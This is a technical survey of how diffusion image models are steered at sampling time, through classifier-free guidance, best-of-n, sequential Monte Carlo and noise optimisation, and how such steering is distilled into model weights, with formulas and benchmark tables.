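# Distilling inference-time search and guidance into diffusion model weights

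## How diffusion models are steered at sampling time, and what it means to distil that

Diffusion models, such as the text-to-image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are neural networks that turn random noise into an image through a series of small denoising steps. Users can get better images by using more computation on each one, for example by running the network twice per step or by generating a hundred candidates and keeping the best. This extra computation has to be repeated for every new image. Distillation moves it into training, where a student model learns from the good outputs of a teacher, which is the original model combined with the extra procedure. The student can then produce similar images in an ordinary run.

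### From noise to image

Training starts from real images. For an image $x_0$, the training program draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The time $t$ runs from a clean image to almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$, the time and the text prompt, and learns to predict the added noise $\epsilon$ under a squared-error loss. Many different images could have produced the same $x_t$, so the best prediction is an average over them. Early in sampling, when $x_t$ is mostly noise, the image implied by that average is blurry. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

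The noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ can be rewritten in several forms. Solving the mixing equation for the clean image gives the estimate $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon)/a_t$. Dividing $\hat\epsilon$ by $-\sigma_t$ gives the score, $\nabla \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\hat\epsilon/\sigma_t$, which is the direction in which the probability density of noisy images increases fastest. Flow models predict a velocity, the rate at which a sample moves along the path between image and noise. On the straight path $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, the velocity is $\epsilon - x_0$. Converting between these forms takes only arithmetic with $a_t$ and $\sigma_t$, so a method stated for one usually carries over to the others.

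To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the clean image and moves to a slightly lower noise level consistent with that estimate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One follows an ordinary differential equation and uses no randomness after the start, while the other follows a stochastic differential equation and adds a little fresh noise at each step. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that current large models take 28 to 50 steps. Compute is usually measured in network evaluations, each of which is one pass through the network.

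The network is deterministic, so a fixed mapping leads from the noises to the final image, as Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. Once the prompt and the weights are fixed, choosing an image means choosing a starting noise, plus the noises of the later steps if the sampler uses them. Each model has its own mapping, so a noise that gives a good image in one model is close to an arbitrary choice for another. When Kim and Lee gave identical starting noises to two large models and ranked the results on eight simple statistics such as brightness and contrast, the average rank correlation was only 0.07 in absolute value.

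Ma and colleagues report that the gains from adding denoising steps, the obvious way to spend more computation, flatten after a few dozen steps. The methods below instead change the direction of the steps or the choice of noise.

### Four ways to spend more on each image

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) is the cheapest and by far the most common. During training the program hides the prompt some of the time, typically in one case out of ten, so that a single network learns to denoise both with the prompt $c$ and without it. At each sampling step the program runs the network both ways and extrapolates:

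$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\hat\epsilon(x_t, c) - \hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

In this convention, which Lai and colleagues use, a guidance scale $\omega$ of 1 means no guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) gives the original formula, $(1+w)\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,c) - w\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)$, in which $w = 0$ means no guidance. Since $\omega = w + 1$, a common default for Stable Diffusion, $\omega = 7.5$, is the same as $w = 6.5$. Papers use both conventions, sometimes without specifying which. Guidance doubles the number of network evaluations, from 50 to 100 for a 50-step image. A higher scale makes images match the prompt more closely but also makes them more alike. Guidance distillation trains one network to output $\tilde\epsilon$ in one evaluation.

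The other methods need a reward model (some papers say "verifier"), a function that scores an image. Usually it is a network trained to predict which of several images people prefer, or how well an image fits its prompt. Best-of-n sampling generates n images from independent noise samples, which takes n full runs, and returns the one with the highest reward. Ma and colleagues tested it on FLUX.1-dev, which needs 30 evaluations for an ordinary image, with a search budget of 2,880 evaluations, enough for 96 candidates. They selected images by their average rank under three reward models. On the 200 prompts of the DrawBench set, the average score from a separate multimodal language model, which was not used for selection, rose from 84.3 to 88.2 out of 100, a real but modest gain for nearly a hundred times the computation.

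Best-of-n fully denoises every candidate before choosing one, whereas Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) shifts computation toward promising candidates during sampling. It runs several partly denoised samples, called particles, in parallel. At chosen steps it scores them and resamples, drawing a new population in which high-scoring particles tend to be duplicated and low-scoring ones dropped. The sampler must add fresh noise after each draw, because a deterministic sampler would turn copies of a particle into identical images. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) ran four particles for 100 steps on Stable Diffusion models with guidance on, for a total of 800 evaluations. They resampled at only five points, the last being the finished image.

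| Model | Sampling | GenEval (prompt agreement) | ImageReward (the reward used for search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | one sample | 0.510 | 0.372 |
| | best of 4 | 0.617 | 0.888 |
| | SMC, 4 particles | 0.629 | 1.006 |
| SDXL | one sample | 0.557 | 0.871 |
| | best of 4 | 0.635 | 1.236 |
| | SMC, 4 particles | 0.649 | 1.298 |

In these results from Singhal and colleagues, SMC beats best-of-4, but most of the improvement comes from having four candidates. SMC's advantage is also more visible on the reward that steered the search than on GenEval, which was not used to steer it.

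SMC's weak point is scoring samples early. A half-finished sample is noisy, so SMC scores the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$ instead, but this estimate is still blurry. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) describes the same dilemma in image editing, where most verifiers are designed for clean images and judge early outputs unreliably, but waiting for more steps loses the benefit of checking early.

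The last method changes only the starting noise, using gradient ascent on the reward. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which is slow and numerically unstable over 50 steps. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik et al., 2024) avoids this by using models that generate an image in a single step. Each iteration generates an image, scores it with four reward models and adjusts the noise to raise the scores. A penalty keeps the length of the noise vector near the value typical of Gaussian noise, because the generator was trained only on such noise. After 50 iterations, each with one forward and one backward pass, the method keeps the best image it generated. On the one-step model SD-Turbo, this took 20 seconds per image and raised the GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62. An earlier method that optimised noise through a 50-step model took 20 minutes per image.

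Counting only network evaluations understates the compute that search uses. Kim and Lee state that their count excludes guidance passes, decoding and reward scoring. Scoring can take up a large share of the total when the generator is fast. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) cut the combined time for generating and scoring by 63.3% by scoring candidates from the generator's internal activations, instead of the standard approach of decoding each candidate and passing it to a multimodal language model.

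### The distribution that search aims at

Reward alone makes a poor target, since the single highest-scoring image may be a freak that no one wants. The usual remedy is to ask for high reward without straying far from the base model. Let $p$ be the base model's distribution of images for some prompt and $q$ any other distribution. The objective is

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

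where $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x) - \log p(x)]$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, give the maximiser, the tilted distribution:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\exp(r(x)/\alpha)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the definition of $p^*$ gives $r(x) = \alpha[\log p^*(x) - \log p(x) + \log Z]$. Substituting this into $J$, the terms in $\log p$ cancel and leave

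$$J(q) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $J$ is largest exactly when $q = p^*$.

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the tilt favours higher-scoring images. If one image scores a point higher than another, the tilt multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{1/\alpha}$, which is about 2.7 at $\alpha = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Singhal and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ in their experiments, which they write as $\lambda = 10$ with $\lambda = 1/\alpha$. Lai and colleagues note that a small $\alpha$ reduces diversity and encourages reward hacking, in which the score rises but what it is meant to measure does not.

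Each kind of steering either samples from this target only roughly or samples from a different distribution. SMC converges to $p^*$ as the number of particles grows, but four particles cannot represent odds of 22,000 to one, and in practice the procedure comes close to keeping the best of them. Best-of-n produces an image $x$ with density $n F(x)^{n-1} p(x)$, where $F(x)$ is the share of the base model's images that score below $x$. No image becomes more than n times as likely as under the base model, and the divergence from that model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ when there are no ties, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and only 3.6 for n = 96. This limit makes best-of-n a fairly safe teacher, but a weak one where good images are rare. Uehara and colleagues raise the same weakness as an objection to selecting samples in general.

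At any one noise level, the CFG score is also the score of a tilted density, $p_t(x)\,p_t(c|x)^{\omega}$, where the reward is the log-probability of the prompt given the image. But Lai and colleagues prove that following these scores from step to step does not in general produce samples from the tilted distribution, even with a perfect network and infinitely small steps. Weighting the samples along the way can correct the mismatch, and *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) derives such weights for a wide class of targets, with an optional reward term. A student that learns ordinary CFG is therefore copying a procedure that works well but whose image distribution has no simple formula.

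### Two directions of the same divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and its direction affects what a student loses. Suppose the target $p^*$ has two equal peaks, narrow bell curves of width 1 centred at −4 and +4, and the student can only produce a single bell curve. The student could sensibly fit either a wide curve centred at 0 that covers both peaks or a narrow one that covers only one peak.

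| Student | Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\Vert\,q)$ | Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p^*)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve over both peaks (width 4.1) | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| Narrow curve on one peak (width 1) | 15.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL averages over samples from the target, so it heavily penalises missing a peak. It therefore favours the wide curve, even though many of that curve's samples fall in the empty valley between the peaks. Reverse KL averages over samples from the student. It favours the narrow curve, because samples in the valley are heavily penalised while missing one peak adds only $\log 2$, or 0.69. For images, the wide curve corresponds to blends and malformed pictures, and the narrow one to clean pictures that all look alike.

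Common training methods differ in which KL they minimise. Fitting a model to a set of search results approximately minimises forward KL, because minimising forward KL is the same as maximising the likelihood of the samples, and the denoising loss is a weighted stand-in for that likelihood. Reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, as the last formula for $J$ shows. So does distribution matching distillation, which trains fast students from the difference between two scores. Two methods with the same target $p^*$ can therefore fail in opposite ways. Forward KL does not restore variety that the teacher has already discarded, so if the search returned only one kind of picture, the student will also make only one kind.

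### What can be trained

The most direct choice is to train all the model's weights, which gives the most freedom but also the most room for damage. Best-of-n can only pick among images the base model makes, whereas a fine-tuned model can drift to images the base model would never have produced.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 parameters to train, compared with 16.8 million for full fine-tuning. After training, the correction can be added into $W$, so sampling takes no more compute than before. The low rank limits how much the model can change, but the model can still overfit the reward.

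A third design freezes the generator and trains a noise refiner, a network that changes the starting noise. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), for example, replaces the 50 gradient steps of noise optimisation with one extra pass. Because the generator does not change, its outputs should stay natural as long as the refined noise still resembles Gaussian noise. The maximum possible improvement is also smaller, because the refiner can only lead to outputs that the frozen generator can already make from some starting noise.

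Finally, the student can be a separate model trained to generate in one to four steps, with the guidance or the reward built in during the same training. This saves computation on both the steering and the sampling steps. A noise that gives good outputs with the teacher does not necessarily do so with the student. Kim and Lee rendered the same 32 noises per prompt with large models and with their released few-step versions, and ranked both sets with three learned reward models. On their main set of prompts, the rank correlation never exceeded 0.12. Knowing which noises suit the teacher is therefore almost no help in choosing noises for the student, so the improvement has to reach the student's outputs as a whole.

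### Measures of quality and variety

Several automatic measures recur in this literature, and a distilled model can do well on each of them while failing at something else.

GenEval measures whether images match their prompts. It has about 550 short prompts about objects, and an object detector tests whether the right things appear in the right number, colour and position. It doesn't measure beauty or realism, and its prompts are far simpler than what users write. VQAScore handles longer prompts. Its score is the probability that a model trained to answer questions about pictures says "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. That model's mistakes carry over into the score, which also reflects little about how good the image looks.

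ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS, now usually HPSv2) are networks trained on human comparisons of images made from the same prompt. Each combines prompt agreement and appearance into one number. Simpler scores measure only one of these, prompt agreement for CLIPScore and appearance for the aesthetic score. In Ma and colleagues' search experiments on FLUX.1-dev, selecting by aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting by CLIPScore raised it to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. All of these models also serve as rewards, and a score that guided the search or the training is poor evidence that the images improved. Better evidence comes from held-out measures, which were not used in either.

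The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. A classification network turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures the gap between the two sets in the mean and covariance of those features. It registers some loss of variety. When Ma and colleagues selected images one at a time by a classifier's confidence, individual images became easier to recognise, while the set lost variance and eventually collapsed. But FID is calculated without the prompts, on images pooled across all of them, so a model that makes nearly the same picture every time for a given prompt can still score well if the prompts are varied enough.

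Same-prompt diversity needs its own test, which generates many images from one prompt with different noises and averages the differences between pairs. LPIPS measures these differences with network features calibrated to human judgements of similarity, and it responds mostly to local appearance and layout. Features from DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images, respond more to content. Neither measure distinguishes useful variety from defects, so a model that produces many different defects can score as diverse.

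The direction of a diversity score also needs checking. LPIPS is normally a distance, so higher values mean more variety, but Eyring and colleagues report it as a similarity, where lower values mean more variety. In their test, noise optimisation moved SD-Turbo from 0.382 to 0.246 on LPIPS and from 0.770 to 0.712 on DINO similarity. The drop in DINO similarity indicates more variety. The LPIPS result agrees only if its figures are similarities, because as ordinary distances they would indicate a sharp loss of variety.

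## Training one network to reproduce classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance is the simplest kind of steering to distil. It needs no reward model or comparison between candidates. At each step, the guided prediction is a fixed combination of two network outputs, so a student can learn it by ordinary regression. *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (Meng, Rombach and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. Later work mostly changes which parameters are trained or which noisy images they are trained on.

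### The basic procedure

The teacher is a finished model that can predict with or without a prompt. Each training update has four steps:

1. Take an image and its prompt $c$ from a dataset, and draw a random time $t$, a noise sample and a guidance scale $\omega$.
2. Mix the image and the noise to get $x_t$.
3. Run the frozen teacher on $x_t$ twice, with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and combine the outputs into the guided prediction $\tilde\epsilon$.
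4. Run the student once on $x_t$, $t$, $c$ and $\omega$, and adjust its weights to bring its output closer to $\tilde\epsilon$.

The loss is a squared error with a weight $\lambda(t)$ for each noise level:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(t)\,\|\hat\epsilon_{\text{student}}(x_t, c, \omega) - \tilde\epsilon(x_t, c, \omega)\|^2\big]$$

Meng and colleagues write the same loss in terms of clean-image estimates, which changes only the weighting. Their student starts as a copy of the teacher, with an added input for the guidance scale that enters the network in much the same way as the time does.

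The student needs 50 network evaluations to generate a 50-step image, instead of the 100 that ordinary guidance needs. Meng and colleagues note that when software runs the two teacher passes together as one batch, as some does, the student reduces peak memory instead of sampling time.

For Stable Diffusion, this stage took 3,000 updates on batches of 512, or about 1.5 million noisy images. Each image requires two teacher evaluations plus a forward and a backward pass through the student. Using the common rule of thumb that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, training takes the equivalent of about 7.7 million evaluations. The student saves 50 evaluations per generated image, so it makes up for the training compute after roughly 154,000 images, which is a small number for a public service but a large one for a single user.

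Meng and colleagues then also reduced the number of steps, and their main scores come from students trained in both stages. The table gives FID (lower is better) on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. The teacher used 1,024 guided steps and the students used 16. The paper's scale is $w = \omega - 1$.

| Guidance scale $\omega$ | Teacher | One student for all scales from 1 to 5 | Separate student for each scale |
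|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 2.92 | 2.44 | 2.97 |
| 1.3 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 9.84 | 9.99 | 10.34 |
| 5 | 23.94 | 26.53 | 27.40 |

A single student closely matches the teacher at low guidance scales but does slightly worse at the highest. FID gets worse as guidance increases because the images become less varied.

*Visual Generation Without Guidance* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a cleaner test of the guidance stage alone, run as a baseline. On DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images of ImageNet classes, guidance lowered FID from 9.34 to 2.11, and the student also scored 2.11. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance lowered FID from 22.55 to 7.87, and the student scored 8.16, which keeps 98% of the improvement.

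### What the student is copying

The regression target is exact at every step, but the distribution of images that the steps produce is harder to describe. In *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025) reject the common description, also used by Chen and colleagues, that guidance samples from a sharpened distribution proportional to $p(x|c)^{\omega}\,p(x)^{1-\omega}$. Their position is in line with the proof by Lai and colleagues mentioned earlier.

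Classifier-free guidance does not sample from the sharpened distribution. Doing so would require sharpening first, then adding noise, and following the score of the result. Guidance instead adds noise to $p(x|c)$ and $p(x)$ separately and sharpens afterwards, which gives a different score at every noise level above zero.

An example in which each image is a single number shows the size of the difference. Suppose all images are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4, those that fit the prompt have mean 0 and variance 1, and $\omega = 2$. Inverse variances combine with the same weights as the log-densities, so the sharpened distribution has inverse variance $2/1 - 1/4 = 1.75$, or variance 0.57. After adding noise of variance 1, its variance should be 1.57. But the guided score at that noise level corresponds to a normal distribution with inverse variance $2/2 - 1/5 = 0.8$, or variance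 1.25. It therefore pulls samples toward 0 too strongly, and the excess accumulates from step to step. Solving the deterministic sampling equation for this case gives a final variance of $1^2/4 = 0.25$, less than half the sharpened distribution's 0.57.

Tang and colleagues link this mismatch to the over-saturated colours and simplified content of strongly guided images. Because of the mismatch, a distilled student can only be judged against the teacher's output, and a student that matched it perfectly would reproduce these flaws too.

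If guidance has no exact target to preserve, there is no strong reason to keep $\omega$ constant. In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025), Galashov, Pokle and colleagues train a small network to choose the scale from the prompt and the two noise levels that a step connects. They train it to make partly denoised samples resemble real images at the same noise level. In a variant, they train it to raise a reward on the clean-image estimate. They report that the basic version improves FID and that the variant improves prompt agreement when CLIPScore is the reward. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses scheduling for a related kind of guidance, which follows the gradient of a separate scoring function and also needs a backward pass through the network at every step. Learned scales alone do not remove the second network evaluation in classifier-free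 guidance. But the regression loss works with any rule for choosing $\omega$, so a sampler with learned scales could serve as the teacher.

### Adapters and guided trajectories

Meng and colleagues trained the student on real images with added noise. During sampling, though, its inputs are noisy images produced by earlier guided steps, which can lie far from the training examples. For example, if a prompt shifts the mean of a bell curve from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance at 1, guidance at $\omega = 4$ produces samples centred on 4, three standard deviations from the mean of the real images for that prompt. A student trained only on noisy real images has had few examples in that region.

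In *Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters*, Jensen and Sadat (2025) therefore collect training examples by running the teacher with guidance and storing every intermediate $x_t$ with its guided prediction. The student is the frozen original model plus small trainable adapters, whose outputs are added to those of its attention layers. For DiT, the adapters have 16 million parameters, whereas full fine-tuning trains 676 million. Training on guided trajectories suits such a small student because its limited capacity goes to the noisy images it will process when sampling. It also saves memory, since the stored predictions replace the teacher during training, and it requires no image dataset.

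The adapters were trained on little data. The DiT adapters used four trajectories for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the text-to-image adapters used one for each of 500 captions. At the reported speeds, training on one consumer graphics card (an RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory) takes about 35 minutes for DiT, 41 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 85 for SDXL, not counting generating the trajectories. Full fine-tuning ran out of memory on both Stable Diffusion models.

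On those two models, the adapters came within 0.2 FID points of guidance. On DiT they scored 5.03, slightly better than guidance at 5.30. When Jensen and Sadat trained the same adapters on noisy real images, the score was 5.54, and full fine-tuning reached 5.66. If full fine-tuning also used noisy real images, as in the original method, then training on trajectories accounts for most of the adapters' lead over it.

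The small win over the teacher deserves some caution because Jensen and Sadat report each method's results at the guidance scale that gave the best FID. The DiT adapters also had lower precision than guidance (0.80 against 0.83), so fewer images looked realistic, and higher recall (0.68 against 0.66), so they covered more of the real variety. Slightly weaker guidance would also lower precision and raise recall.

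### A separate guide network

*Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (Hsiao, Khodadadeh and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate guide network and keeps Stable Diffusion 1.5 frozen. The guide network takes the guidance scale, the time and the prompt, and adds its outputs to the frozen model's internal features. A full version, which also takes the noisy image, has 361 million parameters and reduces computation per step to 67% of that of ordinary guidance. A tiny version has 8 million parameters and reduces it to 51%.

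They trained both versions on noisy real images, for scales from $\omega = 3$ to 10 (in the paper, $g = \omega - 1$ runs from 2 to 9). At 50 steps the FID scores were:

| Guidance scale $\omega$ | Guided teacher | Full guide network | Tiny guide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.5 | 43.1 | 52.3 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 28.9 |
| 9 | 21.0 | 18.2 | 19.7 |

The guide networks work well at high guidance scales and badly at low ones, where they seem to add too little correction. Hsiao and colleagues attribute the poor results to weak guidance, which they say gives poor images anyway. But the teacher scores 17.5 at $\omega = 3$, so most of the loss in quality there must come from the guide network.

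Ninety people also chose between images from the full version and from the teacher. The teacher won 1,005 of 1,806 votes, or 56%. This preference is modest, but too large to be chance if the votes were independent. It also conflicts with the FID scores at high guidance scales, which were better for the student.

The main advantage of this design is that the trained component can be reused. Hsiao and colleagues attached their guide network to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been fine-tuned for watercolour, cartoon and realistic styles. It worked without retraining and achieved CLIP scores close to those of ordinary guidance. Jensen and Sadat likewise combined their SDXL adapters with IP-Adapter and ControlNet, two common add-ons for image inputs. A fully fine-tuned student can't be reused this way, so each custom version of a model may need its own distillation.

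### Training without a guided teacher

Two methods from 2025 produce a single-pass model directly, without first training a model to be guided. Chen and colleagues call theirs guidance-free training. It starts from the guidance formula, solved for the ordinary prediction with the prompt:

$$\hat\epsilon(x_t, c) = \beta\,\tilde\epsilon(x_t, c) + (1-\beta)\,\hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing), \qquad \beta = 1/\omega$$

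No dataset of perfectly guided images exists, so a network cannot learn $\tilde\epsilon$ from data directly. But the left side is the ordinary prediction, and real images with known noise are enough to train that. The method therefore makes the network output $\tilde\epsilon$, mixes this with the network's own prompt-free output, and trains the mixture to predict the true noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\beta\,\tilde\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, \beta) + (1-\beta)\,\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) - \epsilon\|^2$$

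Gradients flow only through the first term, so the prompt-free output needs just one extra forward pass, which makes each update 19% slower than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible network outputs exactly the guided combination of noisy scores, whether or not guidance samples from a sharpened distribution.

The network takes $\beta$ as an input, and training draws it uniformly between 0 and 1. This gives little weight to strong guidance, because only 13% of the draws correspond to $\omega$ of 7.5 or more. The loss also multiplies the network's output by $\beta$, so an error at $\omega = 7.5$ counts about 1/56 as much as the same error at $\omega = 1$. Even so, the reported trade-off between FID and CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is close to that of ordinary guidance, and the CLIP scores are higher than those of guidance distillation.

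Fine-tuning an existing model this way is quick. On DiT-XL/2, it lowered FID from 9.34 to 2.22 in one epoch (one pass through the training images) and to 2.05 after three, already better than guidance. On the smaller DiT-B/2, fine-tuning reached 10.9, worse than ordinary guidance at 9.72, but training from scratch for as long as the base model was trained reached 9.04.

Tang and colleagues instead change the training target. Their method, model-guidance, adds a multiple of the network's own guidance direction to the true noise:

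$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + w\,[\hat\epsilon(x_t, c) - \hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

The predictions in brackets come from a slowly updated average of the network, and gradients do not flow through them. The prediction with the prompt is already guided, so the effect compounds. When the network's output equals its average target, the effective scale is $\omega = 1/(1-w)$, so $w = 0.5$ corresponds to $\omega = 2$, not 1.5. The method beat ordinary guidance on both large ImageNet models that Tang and colleagues tested. On SiT-XL/2, a flow model, throughput rose from 0.39 to 0.76 images per second.

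The next table compares the approaches. FID depends on the number of samples and the reference images, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Method | Model | Training cost | FID without guidance | FID with ordinary guidance | FID of single-pass model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on a guided teacher | DiT-XL/2 | 19% more time per update than guidance-free training | 9.34 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
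| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | | 22.55 | 7.87 | 8.16 |
| Adapters on guided trajectories | DiT-XL/2 | 35 minutes on one RTX 4090 | 12.57 | 5.30 | 5.03 |
| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 41 minutes | 49.94 | 20.94 | 21.09 |
| | SDXL | 85 minutes | 60.30 | 22.82 | 22.98 |
| Guidance-free training (fine-tuning) | DiT-XL/2 | 2% of the original training epochs | 9.34 | 2.11 | 1.99 |
| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | under 5% of the original computation | 22.55 | 7.87 | 8.10 |
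| Model-guidance | DiT-XL/2 | no separate stage | 9.62 | 2.27 | 2.03 |
| | SiT-XL/2 | no separate stage | 8.61 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

The differences between methods are small compared with the gain from guidance itself. If a developer already has a guided model, adapters take the least compute and leave the original intact. Guidance-free training makes more sense for a developer who is training a new model. The evidence for large text-to-image models is weaker than it looks from the table, since most of the clear improvements over guidance are on ImageNet classes, and FID is a poor measure of whether an image follows a long prompt.

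### What users lose

Ordinary guidance lets users change the scale for every image, but a student trained at one fixed scale doesn't, so the developer has to pick the value before training. In small-model tests by Tang and colleagues on DiT-B/2, FID was 7.24 at the best setting but nearly 10 at either end of the range they tried, and each setting needed its own training run of 400,000 updates.

Making the scale an input avoids this and has little effect on quality. Meng and colleagues found that a student with a scale input performed slightly better than students trained for single scales. But Tang and colleagues found that adding the input worsened FID from 7.24 to 8.13 on DiT-B/2, where the unguided model scored 43.5. That difference of less than one point seems acceptable in exchange for an adjustable scale.

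The control still works only within the range covered in training. Jensen and Sadat trained on guidance scales from 1 to 6 and then tested scales outside that range. The fully fine-tuned student failed completely, while the adapters kept producing meaningful images.

Negative prompts are harder to keep. In ordinary guidance, users can replace the empty prompt with a description of what they want to avoid, such as "blurry", and the formula pushes the image away from it. A distilled student has learned to push away only from the empty prompt, and it makes a single prediction from a single prompt, so it has no input for a negative prompt. Some designs still let users apply negative prompts by returning to two passes per step. If the student uses an adapter or a guide network, users can remove it. If the student has a scale input whose range includes $\omega = 1$, they can use that setting, where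 it behaves like an ordinary model. The Stable Diffusion student of Meng and colleagues learned only scales from 3 to 15, so it has no such setting.

Ordinary guidance also works on a distilled student, as Tang and colleagues show with their model. The scales multiply, so a student with a built-in scale of 2, guided again at 1.5, behaves roughly like a model at $\omega = 3$. Guiding the student also requires a second forward pass at each step, which cancels the compute saved by distilling guidance.

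A developer might instead want a smaller network that users can still guide with the usual two passes. Training such a student only to match the guided output can fail even when the loss is zero. Suppose that at $\omega = 4$ the teacher predicts 3 with the prompt and 1 without it, so the guided output is $1 + 4 \times (3-1) = 9$. A student that predicts 6 and 5 also gives 9, and so does one that predicts 9 both times, so both have zero loss. But if the user lowers the scale to 2, the teacher gives 5, the first student gives 7, and the second still gives 9, because the scale has no effect when the two predictions are equal.

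In *DASH*, Al Shafi, Alam and colleagues (2026) show that this happens in practice. They compressed a CIFAR-10 model from 35.8 to 6.1 million parameters. Training on the guided output kept only 68% of the gap between the predictions with and without the class label, and FID rose from the teacher's 5.47 to 13.84. The ratio of the errors in the two predictions was 0.77, close to the 0.75 that the formula implies at $\omega = 4$. Drawing a different scale at each update removes the ambiguity in theory, but it raised the retained gap only to 75%. Their method matches the two predictions separately, which kept 91% of the gap and gave an FID of 8.87. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, its FID was 9.10, compared with 18.43 for training on the guided output.

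Meng's original design avoids this ambiguity because its student makes only one prediction, but it also performed worse when compressed. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, a single-prediction student with 9.0 million parameters scored 16.78. Part of that gap comes from the training schedule, because only the 6.1-million-parameter students inherited the teacher's weighting of noise levels. With a fixed schedule, the method of Al Shafi and colleagues scored 11.47, which is still much better. The near-perfect results for guidance distillation in the table above all come from students at least as large as their teachers, and may not carry over to much smaller ones.

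### Use in released models

Guidance distillation has become a normal step in preparing models for release. Tang and colleagues report that Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX, and Stability AI released distilled versions of their 2024 models that take the guidance scale as an extra input. FLUX.1-dev is one of these versions. In their search experiments, Ma and colleagues count 30 evaluations for an ordinary FLUX.1-dev image, which is consistent with one evaluation per step. Search on FLUX.1-dev therefore improves a model that already has guidance in its weights.

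*Bernini* (2026) distills ByteDance's video model in two stages and uses this method for the first. The student learns to produce the guided output in one pass, and the second stage reduces the number of steps. The paper describes the final student, at 4 evaluations, as comparable in quality to the teacher at 80.

Bernini's full guidance formula has separate scales for the source video, reference images, text and a planned description of the result. Text-to-video generation uses a text scale of 4 and a plan scale of 0.5, while video editing guided by a reference image uses 4 and 1.5, plus an image scale of 3. Computing every term separately would take up to five evaluations per step, or 200 for a 40-step edit, so the teacher's figure of 80 corresponds to a simpler version with two evaluations per step. A single-pass student that kept all four controls would need their scales as inputs and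 training examples that cover their combinations.

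## Distilling guidance and the number of steps together

A network that has learned guidance needs only one evaluation per step, but it still takes dozens of steps. Few-step students need only one to four. Their training can incorporate guidance before or during the reduction in steps, or the user can add it at sampling time. The choice affects the quality and variety of the images.

### Guidance first, then fewer steps

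Meng and colleagues start from the single guided network described in the last section and apply progressive distillation, which repeatedly halves the number of steps. In each round, the current model is the teacher and a copy of it is the student. The teacher takes two deterministic steps from a noisy image, and the student learns to reach the same point from that image in one step. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. The guidance scale remains an input throughout.

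The table gives FID on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels:

| Steps | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 1.3$ | $\omega = 2$ | $\omega = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.74 | 14.85 | 7.54 | 18.72 |
| 4 | 4.14 | 2.17 | 7.95 | 26.45 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 2.05 | 9.33 | 26.62 |
| Teacher, 1,024 | 2.92 | 2.36 | 9.84 | 23.94 |

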